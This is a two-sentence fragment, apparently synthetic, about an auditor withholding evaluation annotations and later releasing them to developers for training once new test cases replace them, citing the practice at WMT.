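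Holding annotations back only delays their use for training. Once the auditor has new cases to replace them, it can release the old annotations to the developers, as happens at WMT.
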